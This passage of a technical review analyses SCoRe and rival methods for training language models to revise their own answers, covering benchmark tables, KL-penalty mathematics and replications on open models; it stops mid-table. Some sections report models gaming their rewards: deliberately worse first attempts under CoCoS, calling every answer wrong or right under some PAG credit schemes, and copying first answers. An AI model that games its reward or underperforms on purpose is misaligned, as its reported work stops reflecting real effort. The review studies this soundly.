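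As first answers improve in Stage II, wrong ones become scarcer and less like those of the base model. In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues therefore sampled the base model repeatedly and used its first answers as additional prompts. The current model wrote a second answer to each, and the checker scored it as usual. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model learns to copy a recorded correction. The extra prompts keep the model training on mistakes that it now rarely makes. Kumar and colleagues report substantial benefits, especially with limited data, but give no figures and do not say which experiments used the technique.

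The preprint describes the two stages as alternating, and the training run it plots has two rounds of each. The later conference version makes the alternation optional. The mathematics run took 3,000 updates with batches of 512, and the code run took 1,500 with batches of 128.

### Results in mathematics and code

Kumar and colleagues tested SCoRe on the same 500 MATH problems and on HumanEval, using the same two Gemini models. For code, they trained on MBPP. For mathematics, they trained on the MATH training set plus the other 4,500 problems in its test set. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

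| Test and method | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Correction gain (points) | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH: base model | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 23 of 237 (10%) | 79 of 263 (30%) |
| MATH: Self-Refine prompting | 52.8% | 51.8% | −1.0 | 16 of 236 (7%) | 21 of 264 (8%) |
| MATH: Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 27 of 238 (11%) | 18 of 262 (7%) |
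| MATH: SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 29 of 200 (15%) | 7 of 300 (2%) |
| HumanEval: base model | 53.7% | 56.7% | +3.0 | 13 of 76 (17%) | 8 of 88 (9%) |
| HumanEval: Self-Refine prompting | 53.7% | 52.5% | −1.2 | 16 of 76 (21%) | 18 of 88 (20%) |
| HumanEval: Pair-SFT | 56.1% | 54.3% | −1.8 | 7 of 72 (10%) | 10 of 92 (11%) |
| HumanEval: SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | +12.2 | 25 of 78 (32%) | 5 of 86 (6%) |

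SCoRe has the largest gain on both tests, and a lucky choice of test problems is unlikely to explain it. It corrected 29 wrong answers and spoiled 7 right ones on MATH, and corrected 25 and spoiled 5 on HumanEval. If corrections and spoiled answers were equally likely, a split this favourable would occur about once in 6,000 tries on either test. This calculation does not cover variation between training runs, and the published tables give only one result per method.

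The abstract reports a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction on MATH. SCoRe's accuracy rises 4.4 points from the first attempt to the second, whereas the base model's falls 11.2, so more than two-thirds of the improvement comes from eliminating that loss. The share of all problems where a correct first answer became wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, which accounts for 14.4 points. The share where a wrong answer became correct rose from 4.6% to 5.8%, which accounts for the other 1.2. The improvement in self-correction over Self-Refine prompting is 5.4 points.

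The 1.2 points somewhat understate the change in repair, because SCoRe's better first attempt left fewer mistakes to correct. As a share of wrong answers, repairs rose from 10% to 15%. Even so, the model mainly learned on MATH to leave right answers alone. It did so without repeating every first answer, unlike Pair-SFT with correct-to-correct pairs, which neither spoiled nor repaired any. SCoRe spoiled no right answers on the two easiest of the benchmark's five difficulty levels, and its repairs outnumbered its spoiled answers by similar margins on the other three.

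The HumanEval result is better evidence of learned repair. The gain from first to second attempt rose by 9.1 points, with 7.3 from more repairs and 1.8 from fewer correct programs being broken. The share of wrong programs that the model repaired nearly doubled, from 17% to 32%. In one published example, the model writes a function that counts the even and odd digits of a number. The first version fails on −12 because it tries to read the minus sign as a digit, and the second takes the absolute value first. All of the benefit on HumanEval came from revision, since the trained model solved 86 problems on its first attempt and the base model solved 88.

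On MBPP-R, which tests the repair of programs written by PaLM 2, SCoRe nearly tied with Pair-SFT (60.6% against 59.8%). SCoRe's advantage was in correcting its own programs, as one would expect from on-policy training.

### Is revising worth the extra text?

On MATH, the base model scores 52.6% on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second, so a user who wants the best answer can ignore the second. SCoRe's final accuracy is 11.8 points above the base model's first attempt. Better first answers account for 7.4 of those points and revision for 4.4.

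Reinforcement learning on single answers also improves first attempts. Kumar and colleagues trained a model this way for comparison, and it scored 61.8% on its first attempt, slightly above SCoRe's 60.0%, but fell to 59.4% when asked to revise. SCoRe's second attempt scored 64.4%, which is 13 more problems out of 500 than the comparison model solved on its first attempt, but producing two answers takes roughly twice as much generated text.

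A model can also use the extra text to write several independent answers and take a majority vote. With 32 solutions per problem, voting over 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers and revising each one once raised it by 10.5 points. Revision was therefore a better use of the other 16 solutions, at least for a model that SCoRe had already trained to revise.

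### A small open model, and more than two attempts

The main results come from closed models, and Kumar and colleagues state that they cannot release the fine-tuned versions. For the ICLR 2025 version of the paper, they added experiments on Gemma 2 2B, a small model with public weights, which they trained over three attempts instead of two.

With three attempts, Stage I has two parts. Stage I(a), as before, rewards the second attempt and holds the first close to the base model. Stage I(b) rewards the third attempt and holds the first two close to the model that Stage I(a) produced, because holding them close to the original base model would penalise the changes Stage I(a) made to the second attempt. Stage II then rewards all three attempts, with a bonus for each improvement on the attempt before. The table gives accuracy on each attempt for MATH and for Functional MATH, a variant not used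 in training.

| Gemma 2 2B after | MATH | Functional MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No training (base model) | 16.8%, 16.8%, 17.0% | 21.4%, 20.7%, 20.9% |
| Stage I(a) | 17.6%, 20.0%, 19.8% | 17.5%, 20.3%, 20.9% |
| Stage I(b) | 16.6%, 18.4%, 23.2% | 17.7%, 20.4%, 24.8% |
| Stage II | 23.0%, 24.0%, 24.0% | 23.4%, 25.7%, 25.6% |

As designed, Stage I kept first-attempt accuracy on MATH within a point of the base model's, while each part raised accuracy on the attempt it rewarded by a little over three points. After Stage I(a), the third attempt was no more accurate than the second (19.8% against 20.0%), so a second revision did not improve accuracy until Stage I(b) trained it.

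On Functional MATH, first-attempt accuracy fell from 21.4% to 17.5% in Stage I(a) despite the penalty. The second attempt reached 20.3%, a gain of 2.8 points over the first but still below the base model's 21.4%. Part of the apparent self-correction at that stage therefore made up for accuracy lost on the first attempt. The penalty limits drift on the training problems but does not directly preserve accuracy on other problems. First-attempt accuracy also fell on MathOdyssey, a much harder set, from 4.1% to 2.3% over the two parts of Stage I.

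Stage II repaired that damage but removed most of the correction gain. On MATH, the improvement from the first attempt to the third was 6.6 points after Stage I(b) but only 1.0 after Stage II, or five problems in 500. Third-attempt accuracy hardly changed, from 23.2% to 24.0%, while first-attempt accuracy rose from 16.6% to 23.0%. This helps users, who now get almost the same accuracy from one attempt as from three. But the small gain from revision looks much like the ordinary collapse, and the progress bonus did not prevent it. More than three-quarters of the first answers were still wrong, so a shortage of mistakes to repair can't explain the small gain. Without counts of repaired and spoiled answers, it is unclear whether the model was copying its answers or making as many worse as better. The remaining gain was slightly larger on the other two sets, at 2.2 points on Functional MATH and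 1.8 on MathOdyssey.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the Gemini models on up to ten attempts at MATH problems, after training on two. The base model's accuracy fluctuated but never exceeded that of its first attempt, and Pair-SFT's did not improve after the second. SCoRe's accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the distribution of responses shifts quickly with each revision, moving further from those in training. This would be the same problem as between the first and second attempts, repeated at every step. But the model may instead have run out of mistakes it could fix, and either explanation would fit the accuracy curve.

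### Removing one component at a time

To find out which parts of SCoRe matter, Kumar and colleagues trained further versions on MATH, each with one component removed or replaced.

| Version | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Correction gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
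| STaR instead of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| Without first answers from the current model | 60.4% | 60.6% | +0.2 |

The last row shows the largest loss of correction gain. When the first answers did not come from the current model, revision added almost nothing, although the first attempt was as accurate as in full SCoRe. Reinforcement learning on mistakes the current model had not made thus failed in much the same way as fine-tuning on them. Old first answers may help in Stage II as a supplement to the current model's own, as described above, but not as a substitute. Replacing reinforcement learning with STaR's filtered imitation, even from a good Stage I model, reduced final accuracy by 6.0 points.

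Stage I and the bonus have smaller effects. Removing Stage I lowered second-attempt accuracy by 3.0 points, or 15 problems, and removing the bonus lowered it by 1.8 points, or 9 problems. Accuracy measured on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, so either difference alone could be due to chance. With only one of the two removed, accuracy still rose by more than two points between the first and second attempts. The table has no row with both removed. Ordinary two-attempt training lacks both, but the published evidence of its collapse comes from curves on training problems, not test scores.

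None of these experiments isolates the first-attempt penalty. Removing Stage I also removes a period of training devoted entirely to the second attempt, and the 3.0 points could come from that training. Kumar and colleagues did not publish results with Stage I kept and β₂ set to zero, which would test the penalty directly, or with a range of β₂ values. They say in the preprint that a first-attempt weight of ten times the general weight worked "sufficiently well", although their run on coding tasks used 25 times, and they mention that the weight could instead adapt during training.

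## How the penalty weight divides change between the two attempts

The mathematics of the KL penalty can partly substitute for the missing experiments on SCoRe's first-attempt weight. Applying the exponential formula for the best policy to two attempts shows how much a given pair of weights would change the first answer and how much it would change the revision. The formula assumes that training can reach every possible policy.

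### The best policy for one answer

Let q be any policy for answering a problem once, and let its score be its expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base model. Multiply the base model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescale:

$$q^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

It follows that log(q/π_ref) = log(q/q*) + r/β − log Z. Averaging this over answers from q, multiplying by β and subtracting the result from the expected reward gives

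$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

Only the last term depends on q, and it vanishes only when q = q*, so the best policy is q* and its score is β log Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula to Todorov and Kappen's work on control theory in the 2000s, which language model researchers largely rediscovered. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has much the same proof and credits Levine (2018).

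With a right/wrong reward, the best score depends only on β and on ρ, the base model's chance of a right answer. Here Z = 1 − ρ + ρe^(1/β), and for small β the best score is very nearly 1 − β log(1/ρ). The 1 is the reward for a right answer, and β log(1/ρ) is the KL penalty for always being right, which is larger on problems the base model rarely solves.

The same weight therefore has different effects on different problems. For the ideal policy to be right 90% of the time, β has to be about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Dymetman suggests choosing the target success rate and calculating β from it, since the rate is easier to interpret. The base model's success rate has a similar role in GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same problem. Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement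 Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the policy's success rate converges to a value set by the base model's rate and the penalty weight, and always above the base model's rate.

### Working backwards from the second attempt

Xiong and colleagues extend the formula to several turns by solving the last turn first. They use the same weight for every turn, but the argument also works if the weights differ. Let w₁ be the total weight on KL₁, the drift in the first attempt, and w₂ the total weight on KL₂, the drift in the second. In SCoRe's Stage I for mathematics, w₁ is 0.11 (the sum of two weights) and w₂ is 0.01.

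Once the first answer y₁ is fixed, the second attempt is a one-answer problem. The ideal second attempt multiplies the base model's probabilities by exp(r/w₂) and rescales, and its score is

$$V(y_1) = w_2 \log \mathbb{E}_{y_2\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_1,p)}\big[e^{r(x,y_2)/w_2}\big].$$

This is what the first answer is worth when only the second earns a reward. The first attempt is then also a one-answer problem, with V in place of the reward:

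$$\pi_1^*(y_1\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\,e^{V(y_1)/w_1}.$$

If a tool or a person replied between the attempts, the first answer's value would be the average of V over the possible replies. *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection* (2025) uses the same backward order to train answering and refining. Its method improves the last turn first, then values each earlier answer by how well the improved later turns perform after it.

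For small weights the result simplifies. Let ρ(y₁) be the base model's chance of a right second answer after y₁. Since V(y₁) is then close to 1 + w₂ log ρ(y₁),

$$\pi_1^*(y_1\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\;\rho(y_1)^{\,w_2/w_1}.$$

The ideal first attempt thus favours answers that the base model would probably have followed with a correct second answer, and the ratio of the two weights determines how strongly. When the weights are equal, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes Bayes' rule, which gives the distribution of first answers among base-model transcripts that end with a correct second answer.

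### An example with SCoRe's weights

Suppose the base model's first answer to a problem is right 50% of the time. Its second answer is right 70% of the time when the first was right and 10% of the time when the first was wrong. These rates are invented but close to Gemini 1.5 Flash's on MATH, which were 53%, 70% and 10%.

Out of 100 base-model transcripts, 35 have two right answers and 5 have a wrong answer followed by a right one. So of the 40 that end with a right answer, 35 (87.5%) also start with one. This is the ideal first-attempt accuracy when both penalty weights are 0.01, even though the objective doesn't reward the first answer.

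With w₁ = 0.11, the exponent falls to 1/11. The odds of a correct first answer rise by a factor of 7^(1/11) ≈ 1.19 instead of 7, so accuracy reaches only 54.4%. The table gives the ideal policy for these and other weights.

| w₁ | w₂ | First attempt right | Wrong answers repaired | Second attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 87.5% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
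| 0.11 | 0.01 | 54.4% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 50.5% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 65.3% | 23% | 64.4% |
| 0.11 | 1 | 99.7% | 23% | 86.2% |

Rewarding only the second attempt therefore pulls the first attempt away from the base model, and the extra weight prevents most of that shift. It also leaves more mistakes to practise correcting, since 45.6% of first answers are still wrong, compared with 12.5% under equal weights. In the last row, the heavier penalty is on the second attempt instead. Revising then incurs a large penalty, so the ideal policy relies almost entirely on getting the first answer right.

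In the formula, the probability of a wrong first answer also depends on how often the base model would repair it. Suppose the base model would repair an arithmetic slip 30% of the time and a misread question 5% of the time. Equal weights multiply the ratio of slips to misreadings by six. With w₁ = 0.11, the ratio grows by a factor of only 1.18, so the extra weight keeps the mix of mistakes, as well as their number, close to the base model's.

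These results depend on how much less likely the base model is to correct a wrong answer than to keep a right one. If it corrected 60% of its mistakes instead of 10%, equal weights would raise first-attempt accuracy only to 54%. Informative feedback between attempts can raise the correction rate in this way, and training may then do little to improve the first answer. *Progress-SQL* (2026) trained models to turn questions into database queries, with feedback after each try. In one experiment, it removed the rule that made late corrections worth less than early ones. The average number of turns fell at first but then rose back to a high level, as the model came to rely on long chains of corrections.

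### Before the model has learned to repair

The ideal policies with w₂ = 0.01 repair almost every mistake, whatever the first-attempt weight, so none of them shows behaviour collapse. They differ only in how often the first attempt needs repair. With both weights at 0.01, raising first-attempt accuracy from 50% to 87.5% improves the best achievable score by only 0.004, equivalent to 0.4 percentage points of second-attempt accuracy. This difference seems too small to explain the collapse that Kumar and colleagues observed.

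The incentive to get the first answer right is much stronger early in training. Suppose the second attempt still behaves like the base model's. A right first answer is then worth 0.7 and a wrong one 0.1, a gap of 0.6, compared with 0.019 once the second attempt is ideal. Making every first answer right would raise second-attempt accuracy from 40% to 70% without any improvement in revision.

SCoRe's weight is far too small to offset an incentive of this size. With the second attempt frozen and w₁ = 0.11, the odds of a right first answer rise by a factor of exp(0.6/0.11), or about 230, and the ideal first-attempt accuracy is 99.6%. Keeping that accuracy at 54.4% would require a weight of about 3.4, roughly thirty times larger. The 54.4% figure assumes that the model can learn to correct its mistakes as easily as it can learn to avoid them.

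SCoRe avoids this pull because it credits each attempt only with its own reward. In Stage I, the best first attempt under any positive penalty weight is therefore the base model's own, and the penalty only has to undo changes that training the second attempt causes through the shared parameters.

Separate credit may also help because a single reward for the whole transcript reinforces a wrong first answer when the second attempt succeeds. *Learning to Correct* (2026), in which the model tries again only after a failure, describes this training signal as noisy and sometimes conflicting. Crediting each attempt separately improved learning in the paper's mathematics and maze tasks.

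### What training can reach

The formula describes the ideal policy, and real training may stop far short of it. At a weight of 0.01, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, so it would usually solve a problem that the base model solves once in 10⁴³ tries. Training can only reinforce answers that appear among its samples, so it would never find a solution that rare. For example, the ideal policy under SCoRe's Stage II objective would get nearly every training problem right on both attempts, but the trained model's second attempts were right on fewer than two-thirds of the test problems.

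Shani and colleagues prove that repeated updates reach the ideal multi-turn policy when the policy is a table with a separate entry for every situation. Each update multiplies a power of the base model's probability, a power of the current policy's probability and an exponential of the action's value. That value is the expected final reward minus future penalties, assuming the model keeps its current policy. It changes as later turns improve, as in the example, where the gap between right and wrong first answers shrinks from 0.6 to 0.019.

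A tabular policy also can't generalise. The formula tilts the policy separately on each training problem and can't tilt it on a problem without a reward, so we can't use it to tell whether a network learns to look for errors or memorises solutions.

The algorithm may not be optimising the stated objective. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, point out that the exponential formula holds only if the reference model is fixed and no other term reshapes the reward. Also, when GRPO reuses answers from a slightly older policy, each answer's penalty should be multiplied by the ratio of the current policy's probability for that answer to the older policy's. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, show that GRPO omits this ratio, so its updates do not in general optimise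 the objective that its penalty weight appears to define.

### Leakage through shared weights

The formula treats the attempts as two policies that can change independently, whereas in a language model the same weights produce both. An update that makes right second answers more probable can therefore change the first answers too. For a small update,

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x) \approx \eta\; g_2\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x),$$

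where g₂ is the gradient of the second attempt's reward and η is the size of the step. The dot product measures how far the update for the second attempt points in a direction that also makes y₁ more probable. Both attempts address the same problem, and a right second answer may be nearly the same text as a right first answer, so considerable overlap seems likely.

This leakage would explain why first answers improved when Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt. Cho and colleagues also report tightly coupled answers when only the second response affects the reward. *MM-ReCoder* also predicts this leakage. In its first stage, several revisions share one first answer, and the model is trained only on the revisions. The current model still writes each first answer, so revising becomes harder as the model improves.

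Researchers can measure the overlap between updates. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) compared gradients from 16 runs of a tool-using model. Gradients for the same kind of token pointed in similar directions, but those for reasoning and for tool use were nearly at right angles. The paper concludes that averaging them forces a compromise. To first order, though, updates at right angles don't affect each other's results, so training one of these skills should change the other very little. The same measurement on first and second attempts would show how much change the first-attempt penalty has to prevent.

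A model with two parameters shows how the penalty limits leakage. The parameter s raises the log-odds of a right answer on both attempts, while u raises them only on the second. Both start at zero. Rewarding the second attempt raises s and u equally, so when its log-odds rise by 2, each parameter rises by 1. If the first attempt began with a 50% chance of being right, that chance rises to 73% even though only the second attempt was rewarded. A penalty on the first attempt pushes s back toward zero but doesn't act on u, so improvement has to come from whatever is specific to revising.

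If the model saw only the original prompt s on both attempts, the penalty would restrain both. On the second attempt, the input also includes the previous answer and the instruction to revise, so the network has some basis for treating the attempts differently. How much the penalty restrains the second attempt depends on how well the network distinguishes the two inputs.

At s = 1, a penalty weight of 0.11 pushes back with a force of about 0.02, while the reward pushes with a force of 0.25 when the second attempt is right half the time. The reward's push fades as the second attempt approaches perfect accuracy, so in this small model the penalty would let the first attempt drift and bring it back only late in training. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) analyses a related case, in which a policy has come to favour one of two equally rewarded tokens in almost every context. If every context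 has its own parameters, the penalty exerts almost no force once the other token's probability is close to zero. If contexts share parameters, those where the base model strongly favoured the other token still supply a force, and even a small penalty can undo the collapse.

In a real model the penalty probably acts sooner, because it measures changes in the whole text. If an update changes the wording of a 300-token answer by 0.01 nats per token without affecting its correctness, the total change is 3 nats. At a weight of 0.11, this reduces the score by 0.33, as much as a 33-point drop in second-attempt accuracy would. The ideal policy in the example avoids this penalty because it shifts probability between answers only according to their value. Updates that spread through shared weights are unlikely to be so selective.

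### Weights that are too small or too large

If the first-attempt weight is too small, first answers drift freely and mistakes become scarce. The second attempt may lose its variety if the general weight is too small. In theory, a tiny weight is enough to keep all right answers in their original proportions, but Dymetman built a small example in which this fails. His policy generates three-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary and is rewarded when the last token matches the first. It chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot represent the ideal policy.

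At a weight of 0.5, the most common sequence had a probability of 37%, and the rest of the probability was spread over about 19 others. At 0.2, three sequences accounted for 97% of the output, and at 0.1 a single sequence did. The six valid sequences that the policy abandoned make up about 49% of the base model's valid outputs. The policy also collapsed at small weights when Dymetman removed the restriction, because the steep early reward drew training towards a few outputs.

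These thresholds belong to a toy problem and don't carry over to language models. Still, SCoRe's general weight is only 0.01, so it probably does little to keep second attempts varied. Copying the first answer, like repeating one valid sequence, is a simple rule that earns much of the reward, which may be why models learn it. Small weights can also slow convergence. Shani and colleagues prove a guarantee for training on preferences between conversations in which a weight ten times smaller can require a hundred times as many updates for the same bound.

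A large general weight suppresses useful changes along with harmful ones. With both weights at 1, the ideal policy in the example repairs only 23% of its mistakes. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a weight of 1.0 as a uniform penalty on every departure from the base model. Even moderate weights can reduce accuracy. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that, on single answers to mathematics problems, GRPO with a weight of 0.04 collapsed later than with smaller weights but was substantially less accurate. GRPO rescales its rewards, so this weight is not directly comparable with SCoRe's.

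In the ideal calculation, raising the first-attempt penalty weight from 0.11 to 1 leaves second-attempt accuracy near 100%, but the formula omits two drawbacks of a large weight. The model doesn't learn to give better first answers, which would be easier to revise, and the penalty can also hold back the second attempt because both attempts use the same parameters.

The best penalty weight may also change during training, because the reward changes the shared parameters less as second answers improve. A fixed penalty weight has to be large enough for when leakage is greatest, so it may be larger than necessary for the rest of training.

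## 2025 to 2026: repeating SCoRe on open models, and rival methods

SCoRe depends on training that can change the second answer while keeping the first roughly the same. Researchers who rebuilt the method on open models found that training sometimes failed under the first-attempt penalty, and that simpler training often worked about as well.

### The penalty on a small model

Cho and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B with SCoRe's Stage I objective on the Python exercises in MBPP. The KL divergence of first attempts, which the penalty should have kept small, rose steeply, and the reward fell to zero. When they set the first-attempt weight to zero, training remained stable.

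They attribute this to how little the model revises. Among failed second attempts, 93% of Qwen's had an edit-distance ratio of 0.05 or less, making them near copies of the first answer, compared with 32% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. When the two answers are nearly identical, the penalty on the first also constrains the second.

To test this, Cho and colleagues taught the model to revise before they applied the penalty. They paired first answers from Qwen with second answers from Gemini and fine-tuned Qwen on the pairs, deliberately overfitting it to MBPP. The resulting model trained without collapsing at a first-attempt weight of 0.25, the value SCoRe used for code.

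The result fits their explanation, but the fine-tuning changed more than how often the model revises. Gemini's corrections also improved the model's second answers, and overfitting made the training problems familiar, so the model could earn rewards from the start. Either change might have stabilised training.

The explanation also does not predict a runaway divergence. If the penalty only held back both attempts, the model should stay near the base model and learn slowly. A model with a huge divergence and no reward scores worse on the objective than the untrained model, which has zero divergence and gets some answers right. The objective did not favour this outcome, so the optimisation must have failed.

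Noise is one possible cause. The settings Cho and colleagues list for their own method use two samples per problem and compare them with each other. If a model solves a tenth of its problems, at most 18% of pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. In the other pairs, if the penalty is included in the reward, it is the only source of difference between the two samples' rewards. At a combined weight of 0.26, a four-nat difference between the samples' log-ratios affects the reward more than whether the program is right or wrong.

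Other experiments suggest that the number of samples and the choice of algorithm matter. In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) cut the number of samples in their version of SCoRe from 32 to 1, and its accuracy on MATH problems fell from 53.6% to 37.5%. In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found REINFORCE unstable even without a KL penalty. They switched to PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update and trains a second network to predict rewards.

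The way the penalty is coded could have the same effect. The gradient of log π_θ averages to zero over a policy's own outputs, so a program that simply differentiates the sampled log-ratios adds noise but doesn't pull the policy back on average. A larger weight adds more noise. That would explain why Qwen diverged only with the first-attempt penalty. But the fine-tuned Qwen trained stably at a weight of 0.25, so noise of either kind can't be the whole explanation.

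Llama-3.2-1B collapsed even without the penalty, though more slowly. It had left its answer unchanged in 99% of failed revisions. Cho and colleagues suspect the cause is the right/wrong reward, which gives a weak model little to learn from. On Qwen, however, their own method worked with a right/wrong reward, reaching 51.2% on the second attempt, compared with 54.2% with a finer-grained reward.

### CoCoS rewards the whole exchange

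The method that Cho and colleagues propose, CoCoS, drops the first-attempt penalty and keeps a general one with a weight of 0.01. Its reward for a two-attempt transcript is

$$R = \gamma r_1 + (r_2 - r_1), \qquad \gamma = 0.5,$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of unit tests that the first and second programs pass. A program that passes three of four tests thus earns more than one that passes two. Both attempts receive credit for the total, whereas SCoRe credits each with its own reward.

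Cho and colleagues intend the first term to keep the first answer from getting worse. But the formula simplifies to r₂ − r₁/2, so for any given second answer, a better first answer lowers the reward. Two fully correct programs get a reward of 0.5, while a program that fails every test followed by a correct one gets 1. The model therefore still has an incentive to fail the first attempt, though a weaker one than when the reward is only the difference between the two scores.

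First answers improved anyway, because a right first answer usually leads to a right second one. After training, Qwen kept 96% of its right first answers on MBPP and repaired 20% of its wrong ones. If each program is scored only as a pass or a fail, a right first answer earns an average reward of 0.46 and a wrong one 0.20. A wrong first answer would earn more if the model repaired more than about 46% of its mistakes, so CoCoS may work best on models that are still poor at revising. Setting γ to 2, which rewards both answers, made training unstable.

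On MBPP, the trained Qwen model scored 45.0% on its first attempt and 54.2% on its second, repairing 55 wrong programs and breaking 9 right ones. Its first-attempt score before this training was 9.0%. Cho and colleagues had by then fine-tuned the model on other programming data so that its output would run, and they tested it without examples in the prompt. The original model, given three examples, scored 43.8% and then 44.6%, so much of the first-attempt gain was a return to earlier accuracy. Compared with the original model, CoCoS raised the first attempt by 1.2 points and the second by 9.6.

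The gain was smaller on problems from other sources. On HumanEval, accuracy rose from 29.3% to 32.3% between attempts, and on ODEX, a set of 439 Python problems, it rose from 23.0% to 28.9%. Rewording the request to revise reduced Qwen's gain on MBPP from 9.2 points to 7.2, so the gain did not depend entirely on the original wording.

### A larger gain with a worse final answer

Cho and colleagues also trained a baseline on a fixed set of prerecorded first answers, rewarding only the revisions. The table compares it with CoCoS in the two cases where its correction gain was largest. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B is another small open model. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

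| Model and test | Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Correction gain (points) | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, MBPP | Fixed first answers | 36.4% | 55.4% | +19.0 | 99 of 318 (31%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, MBPP | CoCoS | 48.2% | 60.4% | +12.2 | 65 of 259 (25%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ODEX | Fixed first answers | 10.9% | 24.6% | +13.7 | 62 of 391 (16%) |
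| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ODEX | CoCoS | 23.0% | 28.9% | +5.9 | 26 of 338 (8%) |

The baseline has the larger gain in both cases and repairs a larger share of its mistakes. But its final answers solve 25 fewer of the 500 MBPP problems and 19 fewer of the 439 ODEX problems, so CoCoS is the better choice for a user who wants correct programs.

On ODEX, most of the baseline's gain from revision makes up for first-attempt accuracy lost in training. Before this training, Qwen solved 21.2% of the problems on its first attempt. Training on revisions nearly halved that figure, and revision then raised accuracy to slightly above 21.2%.

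The baseline also shows that training on one attempt can strongly change the other. Although it never rewarded a first answer, Qwen's first-attempt accuracy on MBPP rose from 9.0% to 46.4%, and DeepSeek-Coder's rose from 16.6% to 36.4%. SCoRe's first-attempt penalty is meant to limit this effect, which occurs because both attempts share the same weights. In this case, the effect helped on problems like those in training but did harm on ODEX.

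When Kumar and colleagues trained SCoRe without first answers from the current model, the gain from revision almost vanished. The fixed-answer baseline had less consistent results on MBPP, gaining 19.0 points with DeepSeek-Coder and 2.2 with Qwen but losing 0.2 with Llama. Recorded first answers can evidently be enough for some models, at least when training starts from low accuracy.

### PAG checks an answer before revising it

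SCoRe and CoCoS request a second answer whether or not the first needs correcting, and small models are poor at judging whether it does. When Cho and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B to judge its own programs, it accepted 88% of the wrong ones. On the same task, GPT-4.1 accepted 34% of the wrong programs it was given.

PAG (Policy as Generative Verifier) trains this judgement directly. The model solves a problem, checks its solution step by step, and then judges whether the answer is correct. It writes a new answer only if it judges the previous one wrong. During training, the model earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer and each correct judgement. Revised answers also receive a progress bonus like SCoRe's, with α = 1 instead of 10. PAG uses no KL penalty and no separate first stage.

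Jiang and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B in this way. On MATH500, a standard selection of 500 MATH problems, training raised the share of its wrong answers that the model recognised from 4.4% to 65.8%, and the share of its right answers from 52.9% to 91.2%. Before training, the model did worse than random guessing, which suggests that many of its checks lacked a verdict in the required form. Part of the improvement may therefore come from following the format.

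Even after training, the model found mistakes far more often than it fixed them. Its first answers were right 62.2% of the time and its final answers 65.2%. Based on its recognition rates, it correctly flagged a wrong first answer on about 25% of all problems and mistakenly flagged a right one on about 5.5%. To gain three percentage points overall, it must have fixed between 12% and 34% of the wrong answers it flagged. The lower figure assumes that it spoiled none of the right answers it flagged, and the upper figure assumes that it spoiled all of them.

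PAG also supports giving each attempt only its own reward. When Jiang and colleagues let later rewards count towards earlier turns, the model learned to call every answer wrong, because a false verdict could earn credit by triggering another answer, which might be right. When they rewarded only the last output, whether answer or verdict, the model learned to call every answer correct. Giving each output only its own reward, as SCoRe does, prevented both failures without any KL penalty.

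Distribution shift also affects the checking step. Jiang and colleagues trained one checker on solutions from the original model and another on fresh solutions from the changing policy. On a separate test of mathematical judgement, the first scored 72.0% and the second 78.1%, close to the full method's 78.5%. The second checker also led to better final answers.

### How SCoRe compares with plain training

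Jiang and colleagues wrote their own version of SCoRe because Google DeepMind's was not public. They compared it with plain two-attempt training, which has no verdicts and no special first stage. Bao and colleagues made a similar comparison while testing SCOP, their method for training a model to write a solution, a critique and a correction. Their baseline, REFT, rewards correct results without SCoRe's additions.

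The table gives accuracy before and after revision. The third row averages accuracy on MATH500 and three other sets of math problems, and the last two rows are for a 500-problem MATH test.

| Tested by | Model | Plain training | SCoRe | The researchers' own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
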